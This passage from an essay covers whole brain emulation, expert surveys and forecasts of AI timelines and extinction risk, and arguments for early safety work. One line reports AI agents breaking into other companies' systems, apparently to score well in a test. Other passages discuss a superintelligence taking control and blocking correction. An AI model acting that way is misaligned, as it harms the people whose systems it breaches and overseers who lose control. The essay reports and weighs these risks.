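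Memory may be a bigger constraint than arithmetic. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* starts from a more detailed model that needs 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second, and finds shortcuts that reduce this by more than a factor of ten. It estimates that storing the state of every synapse would take 3 to 5 petabytes, and that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. That chip count looks optimistic, since 3 to 5 petabytes would fill 37,500 to 62,500 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Even with 20,000 chips, at $2 an hour each, running one emulation would cost $40,000 an hour.

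### Maps of small brains

In 2024, researchers published the complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord followed in September 2026. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls it the largest brain map to date.

For mammals, researchers have mapped only fragments of the brain. The largest is a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of its brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons, slightly fewer than the whole fly brain. Software found 523 million synapses in it, but people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. A human sample of about the same size contains some 16,000 neurons, and people had fully checked 104 of them by the time of the 2025 report.

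A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's and more than three million times as many connections. The cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome in the 1980s to about $100 in recent projects on small animals. Schons calculates that it would have to fall to about one cent per neuron for a human connectome to cost less than a billion dollars.

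### Why a wiring diagram is not a working model

Suppose a neuron receives signals from three others and fires when they add up to at least 1. If each signal contributes 0.4, the neuron fires only when all three arrive together, but if each contributes 0.5, any two are enough, even though the wiring is the same. Electron microscope images show the shapes of cells but very little of the chemistry that sets the strength of each signal. Researchers can try to work out these strengths by recording the neurons of a living animal and then scanning the same animal's brain, but such paired data are extremely rare.

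Nobody has built a convincing digital version of the worm *C. elegans*, although it has only 302 neurons and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Sceptics often bring this up, along with the Blue Brain Project, which set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain and fell short of several of its goals. On the website of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Schons answers that there were no computational models of a worm in 2005, whereas researchers now have whole insect brains and several prototype models. His better answer, in the essay, is that worms are unusually hard to record. A crawling worm twists into loops and swings its head by nearly twice the head's width every second, and the best recordings capture about half the neurons of a worm that is held still. This makes the worm a less damning example, but recording a whole mammal's brain neuron by neuron is even further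 off. Any human emulation would have to infer much of the brain's activity from its structure, and nobody has shown that this can be done.

Learning is even harder to emulate. Synapses strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and the brain grows and prunes them over days and weeks. Most models leave these changes out, so at best they might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes without forming a new memory. Scientists can't watch the changes happen, because imaging at the necessary resolution destroys the tissue. The memo suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might resemble a person on long-term medication, recognisable but with a different personality. For anyone who wants to upload alignment researchers, this gap matters more than any other, because a researcher who can't remember new results would be of little use.

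### The virtual fly of 2026

Working models of the fly brain already exist. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, turned the connectome into a network of very simple neurons and sent simulated sugar signals into its taste cells. Activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, much as it does in real flies. The group also modeled grooming in a similar way. Most of the virtual brain stayed silent during the feeding test, and the model could not learn.

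In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body. The Decoder covered the company's claim in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. In the company's video, the simulated fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean itself when virtual dust builds up, and then eats.

The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something much more modest. The brain model sends a few commands, such as "turn" or "go forward", and separate software, which engineers had trained to imitate a walking fly, moves the legs. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each command affects the body, and they use only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a real fly's brain. The visual system is present but has little effect on behaviour. Hunger, hormones and learning are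 largely missing.

Eon has therefore shown that a connectome can help to produce a few recognisable behaviours, but it has not copied a fly. Schons thinks any real emulation needs an accurate wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, hormones and other chemical influences, and wiring that changes with experience, and he says no existing model has them all. A model of the brain alone may also miss part of what controls behaviour. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a June 2026 map of the fly's whole nervous system, which suggests that local circuits around the body control much of what the fly does.

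The closest thing to a human-scale brain model is a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China. It ran 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips at 1/120 of normal speed. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of their own brains and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, several times fewer than the real number. The project showed that a computer can simulate that many simple neurons, but it did not reproduce anyone's mind.

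### Human values at high speed

The case for uploading people before building superintelligence is that it avoids much of the alignment problem. Developers don't know how to give an AI system human values, but a faithful copy of a decent person would already have them. Copies of trusted researchers could then work on alignment at high speed, or make themselves more intelligent in careful steps. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a true emulation would be "aligned or mostly-aligned" and could do a lot of good.

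The essay objects that long before anyone could emulate a whole person, researchers would learn how parts of the brain learn and reason, and AI companies could use those discoveries. It estimates that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm, and that most projects that make progress would stop in that range. Filling the gaps with machine learning would make matters worse, because the result might be capable without being human in the ways that matter. Eth (2017) reports that Bostrom similarly considered AI loosely modelled on the brain more dangerous than either emulation or AI designed from scratch, because it would be too messy to align easily and might lack human compassion.

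The disagreement depends partly on whether engineers can copy a brain without understanding it, as Sandberg and Bostrom believed. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* argues that engineers would almost certainly understand the brain's learning methods first, and that somebody would then build brain-like AI before any emulation was ready. The post still favours mapping brains, and a commenter on the essay about harm explains why these positions might be consistent. The commenter thinks that the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning method, which small studies will uncover anyway, and that large-scale maps would help most with human drives such as compassion, which depend on thousands of small, idiosyncratic groups of neurons elsewhere.

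I find the objection convincing about the order in which discoveries would come, but less convincing about how much harm they would do. AI has advanced a long way with little recent help from neuroscience, and the memo roughly estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring more advanced AI forward by about a day. The effect would have to be much larger for the objection to hold.

Copies would also be vulnerable in ways that people are not. An emulation is a file, so whoever holds it could run it without its consent, delete its memory of refusing a task and ask again, or adjust its personality until it obeyed. *Digital people could make AI safer*, which supports the idea, also mentions the danger of misuse. Good security would help against thieves but not against the company or government that owned the computers. An honest person also might not stay trustworthy after being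 uploaded, copied a thousand times and given enormous power. The memo adds that developers can inspect and test a language model much more thoroughly than they have tested any human.

People also dispute whether the copy would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers imagined replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that work identically. The person would go on behaving normally, so if their consciousness disappeared, it would have to fade without their noticing or vanish at a single replacement. He found both implausible and concluded that a good enough upload would be conscious. Searle and others argue that a simulation of a process is not the process, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. The question of identity is harder, because a scan that left the original alive would produce two people, and the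 original would have little reason to regard the other as themselves. Chalmers thought gradual replacement was the safest way to survive uploading and was less sure about destroying the brain and starting a copy. For alignment research, the copy only needs to think and act like the original. But if copies can suffer, running thousands of them on demand could be a serious wrong, and volunteers would want to know whether they would survive being uploaded.

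Fast emulations might also build the unsafe AI they were meant to prevent. Copies of a brilliant AI researcher could work on capabilities as easily as on safety, and a company in a race would be tempted to use them for both. How much this matters depends on their speed. Bostrom's example of speed superintelligence was an emulation running ten thousand times faster than a brain. The memo puts the limit at about five times brain speed with present hardware, because thousands of chips have to exchange signals for every tenth of a millisecond of brain time. At that speed, an hour of the emulated person's work would cost about $8,000. Specialised chips might do far better, but slow and expensive emulations would do little to increase or reduce the danger from AI.

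### Would there be time?

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had one advantage over AI, in that people could measure how far away it was. AI has since advanced much faster than emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. Schons's optimistic guess is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though he says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. He also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains, so it would be a generic human rather than a copy of one person. That would undercut the plan to upload people whom others already trust.

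Advanced AI could speed up brain emulation by tracing neurons and designing experiments, but cells take months to grow in a dish, and a careful team would test the whole process on mice before destroying a human brain. According to the memo, even if AGI arrived tomorrow, emulation would take about six more months at best and quite possibly over a year. In a fast intelligence explosion, that is long enough for AI to become far more capable than any emulation.

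Emulation could therefore come first only if governments held AI back, either for decades or once it could do most of the neuroscience but before it advanced much further. The memo gives about a 1% chance that emulations would be useful for safety and that countries would agree to such a halt, though nobody can calculate that figure with any confidence.

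## How soon do experts expect superintelligence, and have they been right?

Uploading and genetic enhancement would both take decades, so whether either could help depends on how soon AI overtakes people. Researchers have been asking experts when this will happen for more than ten years, but they usually ask about a lower threshold than superintelligence, such as AI that can do all human work.

An early poll, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), asked when to expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of it by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The median respondent also gave a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence. About two-thirds of the 170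 respondents had attended conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI, so most of them already took the subject seriously.

### One survey, two dates

AI Impacts has since run a much larger series of surveys. In 2023 its researchers wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes the answers of the 2,778 who took part. The researchers asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*.

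| Machines outperform people at | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

These dates make little sense together. Respondents put the second milestone 69 years after the first, but it should arrive no later than the first, because occupations consist of tasks and a machine that can do every task can do every occupation.

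Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, which also appeared in their 2016 and 2022 surveys. It may arise because people who got the occupations question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may bring to mind obstacles that the words "every task" do not. Some respondents may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told not to.

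Grace and colleagues divided respondents at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. The size of the gap between their answers suggests that many respondents had no settled date in mind and worked one out from whatever the question made them think of. The claim that AI researchers expect machines to surpass us by 2047 is based on answers to only one of the questions.

Another difference in wording had a large effect. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and the other half for the chance by a given year. For the tasks milestone, the first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, while the second group's implied 34 years. The published estimate of 2047 combines the two.

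Grace and colleagues produced the survey's overall forecast by fitting a curve to each person's answers and then averaging the curves. Suppose three researchers put the chance of reaching the milestone by 2047 at 95%, 40% and 15%. The overall forecast would be 50%, although two of the three think the milestone probably won't be reached by then. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgment calls.

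The change over time may be more informative than the dates. Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% date for AI doing every task moved by only one year. It then moved by thirteen years over the next year, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Researchers seem to have reacted to progress more than they anticipated it.

### How likely researchers think extinction is

In the 2023 survey, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of all respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes that bad. The median answer was 5% for most wordings and 10% for one.

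Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the survey leaned towards an alarmist view. Worried people might be more willing to answer, and only about 15% of those invited did. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that respondents were paid, and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, which suggests that the result did not depend on the most worried people.

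This finding is a good answer to the charge of bias. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation would have given less than 10%, about 6% to 8% of the researchers contacted would still have given 10% or more, and that worst case is very unlikely. But it also weakens the 5% as a forecast. If people who can barely remember thinking about a subject give the same number as everyone else, the number probably does not come from careful analysis.

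AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in 2026. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that over half of the 1,580 respondents gave at least a 10% chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and that 72% wanted more priority for AI safety research. Most respondents were academics with no company affiliation, which Alexander cites as evidence against the theory that AI companies invented the danger to promote their products. The 72% figure is easier to interpret than the risk estimates because respondents only had to state a preference, but it doesn't show how much other research they would give up for more safety research.

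Researchers gave a different picture when asked an open question. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey in which over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries said what worried them most about AI. Their answers suggest that the existential threat is not their main worry, though according to AI Impacts only 4% of the people invited took part. The two surveys need not conflict, because someone can worry most about disinformation and still put the chance of extinction at 5%.

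### Safety leaders, forecasters and officials

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a 2025 report on the future of the field. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The society's members work on many kinds of AI, including some that have lost ground to neural networks, and might be more inclined than company researchers to see limits in the dominant method. The result is also little help in predicting dates, because a respondent who doubted current approaches could still expect someone to find the missing ideas next year. It is unclear, too, whether "current approaches" would include the methods that have since taught models to reason through long problems.

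People who work on existential risk give much earlier dates. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in the field asked attendees when there would be a 50% chance of AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median answer from the 59 who agreed to share their responses was 2033. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

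Much of the difference from the AI Impacts surveys is probably due to who was surveyed, since people who think AGI is a century away rarely make careers in AI safety. One critic of the summit survey said the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas. The summit's milestone is also easier to reach, because it leaves out up to a tenth of jobs. However, several attendees said they had given later dates because of physical work such as construction, and would expect AI to automate office work sooner.

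People outside such groups now give early dates too. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey on AI and national security by the Institute for Security and Technology, gives a median best guess of 2032 for AGI. A third of its respondents expected AI to be operating irreversibly beyond human control within ten years.

| Who answered | What the AI can do | Median or combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
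| Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents, 2012–13 | Most professions | 2040–2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |
| 59 leaders in existential risk, 2026 | Over 90% of 2025 jobs | 2033 |
| IST's respondents, 2026 | AGI | 2032 |

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys computer scientists, economists, industry figures and successful forecasters every month to avoid a narrow sample. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports the first results. The institute asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outcompetes every human software engineer and compresses years of research into weeks. The average answer was 23%. The institute at first presented this as a 23% chance of the scenario, but corrected its report after critics pointed out that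 the two are not the same.

The panel's experts still disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them gave an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, while another quarter gave 30%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found in spring 2026 that both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact in the previous nine months.

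Opinion about what to do may be changing as well. In the AAAI survey, about 70% of respondents opposed halting research towards AGI until people could fully control it. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The two results do not measure a trend, because the surveys questioned different people and slowing down is a much milder step than halting.

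### Recent forecasts have mostly been too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI specialists and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025.

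The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). The superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the specialists scored 0.84. A guess of 50% would have scored 0.25. One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times, but repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence.

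In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of forecasts, including his own, and found a run of underestimates. The table also includes a programming test from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, score on the FrontierMath benchmark, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
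| Median expert, score on hard programming problems | 33% by end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed, on one set of problems |
| Most forecasters, METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters, combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers in the 2024 survey, solution of a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |

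The last of these was wrong by 28 years, and Todd did little better, giving such a solution only a 7% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers most often named jobs in computing and mathematics as likely to be among the last automated. AI has since advanced fastest in those two fields.

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd suggests that when they predicted something within six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to eighteen. He attributes many of his own errors to uncertainty about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He had also assumed that a benchmark score that rose from 2% to 4% would later rise from 10% to 12%, when steady progress would have doubled it again, to 20%.

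Todd had argued since March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to discuss, so his selection could favour the conclusion that people were too cautious. But he also names forecasts that held up, such as most forecasters' expectation that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. His own prediction for AI revenue may prove too high. The forecasting errors are also related, because a model that reasons better will beat expectations in both mathematics and programming. They may therefore reflect one large mistake about how fast AI would improve at problems whose answers can be checked.

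### The dated steps of AI 2027

AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, is unusual among forecasts of superintelligence because it describes the steps leading up to it. In the scenario, AI assistants make the leading company's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. A superhuman programmer follows in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August and a superintelligence by the end of that year.

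METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in autumn 2026, mostly because of AI. That fits between the first two steps, although METR measured something slightly different. Google DeepMind's steadier progress fits less well. Todd cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the predicted speed. Revenue has grown faster than predicted. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year by then.

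If progress continues at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, the superhuman programmer would arrive 26 to 33 months after publication instead of 23, between mid-2027 and the start of 2028. Superintelligence would arrive after 36 to 46 months instead of 32, between spring 2028 and early 2029. But this calculation assumes that the pace relative to the scenario stays the same in the later steps, when AI takes over research and progress becomes far faster. Events so far have tested only the part of the scenario that resembles ordinary fast progress.

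*AI 2027* follows the path its writers considered most likely, which need not be close to the middle of their range of forecasts. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is much less certain about the date than the title suggests. In January 2026 he gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195.

### Older predictions that came out wrong

The recent run of forecasts that underestimated the pace of AI progress follows a long history of overestimates. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would clearly outperform them within five years, but hospitals still need them. In April 2024 Elon Musk said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year, or within two years. By late 2026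 the best models had beaten every mathematician at some problems but still did worse than Epoch AI's ordinary staff at Epoch's own work.

These predictions failed for a similar reason. The forecasters saw a machine do something difficult and assumed that machines would soon do the rest of human work, or the rest of a doctor's job. Someone who infers from the 2026 results in mathematics that superintelligence is near could be making the same mistake.

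The failures also made academics wary. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) recalls that AI researchers had a reputation for promising too much after the "AI winters", and that they preferred producing rigorous results to talking about the future. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI, which convenes a panel of experts every few years, reflected that caution. The first panel, in 2016, saw no imminent threat to humanity and thought that machines with lasting goals of their own were unlikely in the near future. The second, in 2021, concentrated on dangers such as disinformation, discrimination and too much faith in technical solutions. The 2016 judgment has held up reasonably well. AI agents have broken into other companies' systems, but apparently to do well in a test rather than to pursue a lasting goal.

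Cautious predictions about what AI will be able to do have proved less accurate. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* observes that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers confidently say AI won't be able to do soon.

### From forecasts of capability to forecasts of extinction

A forecaster who predicted past benchmark scores accurately deserves more attention when predicting the next ones. Superintelligence is harder to predict, because it also depends on skills that benchmarks measure badly, such as choosing problems, and on whether AI speeds up AI research. Whether it would cause human extinction depends on still more, including what goals such a system would have and how well people would respond, and knowing how quickly scores rise helps very little with those questions.

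In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. Months of debate, with prizes for persuasive arguments, hardly narrowed the gap. When the institute later checked the short-term questions, it found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk, so neither group can cite its record as proof that it is right about extinction. The superforecasters' poor result on the Olympiad is a reason to distrust their dates for AI progress, but it does not show that 0.38% is too low.

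Individual estimates vary even more. Alexander cites Hinton's range of 10% to 50% and Kokotajlo's figure of about 80%, but also cites Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and says he isn't worried. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI to found an alignment nonprofit, now sees "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term". Among tournament participants, excluding the few who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%.

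Pinker objects to such probabilities, and there is a strong case for his view. An insurer can calculate the chance that a house will burn down because many houses have burned down, but there is no such record for superintelligent machines. And if a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to learn from it. The institute's own work shows how unstable the numbers can be. When it asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5% if they gave a percentage and one in 15 million if they gave odds as "1 in" some number.

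Grace answers that people have to guess anyway. A government that decides whether to regulate AI is guessing how dangerous AI is, even if it never writes down a number, and the guesses of many informed people may be better than the unspoken guess of whoever makes the decision. She accepts that the survey forecasts are not very reliable. But people used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and even a rough survey is enough to refute that.

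The surveys are good evidence that serious concern is common among AI researchers, but a government can't use them to determine whether the danger is 1% or 20%. A policy that makes sense only at one of those figures needs other support.

Respondents may not believe their own answers in the ordinary way. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* describes researchers who say that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon, but who seem to live as they did before.

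## Why work on superintelligence before it exists?

A researcher can accept that superintelligence is possible and dangerous and still think it is too early to work on it. The best-known statement of this view came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, at a conference in March 2016. "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," he said, according to Higginbotham's *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016). He didn't object to committees studying the danger, but he did not want to sit on one. In a written answer the same year, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity*, Ng applied the comparison to superintelligence and added that nobody had landed on Mars yet.

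In a 2015 interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overcrowding and pollution on Mars. These might one day kill people there, and the deaths would matter, but nobody can do anything useful about it now. Ng thought some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, which was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". He expected human-level AI to need very different algorithms from the ones he knew, and he worried more about jobs.

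In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) compares doubts about AI risk to other kinds of scientific scepticism. The comparison fits Ng poorly, because he was judging how researchers should spend their time. But his judgment combines two claims, that the danger is distant and that nobody can usefully work on it, and the second does not follow from the first. Astronomers have spent decades tracking large asteroids, although the chance that one more than ten kilometres wide will hit the Earth in the next century is about one in 150 million.

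### Etzioni's survey and the reply

In March 2016, the AAAI sent a one-question survey to 193 of its fellows on behalf of Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI. The survey included Bostrom's older definition, which compares superintelligence with the best human brains, followed by the question "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41%) replied, and AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives their answers.

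| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline stating that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

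Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, answered Etzioni in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that Bostrom's argument does not depend on superintelligence being near. They also object that Etzioni had not asked about danger. Bostrom had asked the hundred most-cited AI researchers about it, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad for humanity on balance, or catastrophic. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was still worried. They argue that, by Etzioni's logic, we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change if most experts think they are more than 25 years away.

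Dafoe and Russell were right that a survey about when superintelligence will arrive cannot show that experts see no threat, but Etzioni's numbers are more relevant to Ng's question. If 74 of 80 experts expect superintelligence to take more than 25 years or never arrive, that is a reason to ask what research done today could achieve. In his published response, Etzioni conceded little on this and ended by saying that time would tell.

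Dafoe and Russell also warn against trusting experts who say a technology will never arrive. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The example is hand-picked, and experts can also expect a breakthrough decades too early, as Herbert Simon did in 1965.

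### Reasons to start early

The usual argument for starting early is that a failure could be disastrous. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more unlikely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. In 1986 engineers warned that cold weather could make its elastic seals fail, but managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the seven crew members died. Price concludes that people who dismiss the danger from AI have a heavier burden of proof than people who raise it, because a mistaken dismissal could do much more harm than a mistaken warning.

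That is a good rule for deciding which risks deserve attention, but it does not show what to do about them. The *Challenger* engineers had designed the part they were worried about and knew that waiting for warmer weather would help, whereas a research programme on superintelligence might not help.

Some useful work also takes a long time, however much money people spend on it. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), compares it to a skyscraper, where builders must finish one storey before starting the next. New fields grow slowly too. When Ord met Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, a term Ord did not understand. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, as Ord recalls in *Broad Timelines* (2026). While a field has few people, each newcomer can also take on an important question that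 would otherwise go unanswered.

Early decisions may also be hard to reverse. A company that has built its products and data centres around one kind of AI will find it expensive to switch if researchers later show that another kind is safer. In the extreme case, a superintelligence that had taken control might not let anyone correct the mistake.

We could wait if we knew that a clear warning would come in time. Etzioni later suggested several warning signs, which he compared to canaries in a coal mine. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists them as self-driving cars, AI doctors, AI that can formulate its own learning problems, and limited versions of the Turing test. In one such test, a machine must work out what a pronoun refers to in an ambiguous sentence. Language models can now do this well, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities,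 but people still disagree about whether superintelligence is close. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are already happening, when there will be time for only the crudest responses. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says that one common mistake is to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

### The arithmetic for people alive today

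A rough estimate of the benefit needs only three numbers:

expected lives saved = people alive × risk of catastrophe × share of the risk the work removes

About 8.2 billion people are alive. If superintelligence has a 5% chance of killing them all, the expected loss is 410 million lives. A 5% chance is close to the median answer in the AI Impacts surveys, although respondents were also counting outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control. A research programme that removes one thousandth of the risk, lowering it from 5% to 4.995%, saves 410,000 lives in expectation, and one that removes a millionth saves 410.

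The table repeats the calculation with 0.38%, the median superforecaster's estimate from the 2022 tournament, and with 25%, the estimate that leaders in the field of existential risk gave in 2026.

| Risk | Work removes a thousandth of it | Work removes a millionth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 31,000 lives | 31 lives |
| 5% | 410,000 | 410 |
| 25% | 2,050,000 | 2,050 |

The case for working on superintelligence now depends at least as much on how much the work helps as on the size of the risk, which people argue about constantly. Moving from the lowest risk to the highest multiplies the benefit by about 66, while raising the work's effect from a millionth to a thousandth multiplies it by 1,000. We know least about this effect, because nobody has built a superintelligence and so we have no record of which precautions worked.

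Whether a research programme is worth its cost depends on how much of the risk it removes. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) cites an estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets can save a life from malaria. At that price, and with a 5% risk, a programme that removes a thousandth of the risk is worth up to about $2 billion. One that removes a millionth is worth only about $2 million, which would pay for a small research team for a few years at most.

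In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley make a fuller case based only on the interests of living people. They combine Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) and spread the total evenly over ten decades. This gives an average American about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They conclude that governments should spend much more on prevention. For pandemics, they can point to fairly concrete measures, such as prototype vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses. For AI, they call for much more alignment work, though its effect is harder to estimate.

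### What future generations add

The calculation changes enormously if it includes people not yet born. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, uses estimates of the number of future lives that range from 10^14 to 10^24. The lowest assumes that humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. Reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would save an expected million lives on the lowest estimate and ten quadrillion on the highest.

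The effects of most things we do today probably fade over the centuries, but Greaves and MacAskill argue that some outcomes last. If humanity dies out, it will not evolve again. A superintelligence that took over the world, or an authoritarian government that built one first, might keep control for a very long time.

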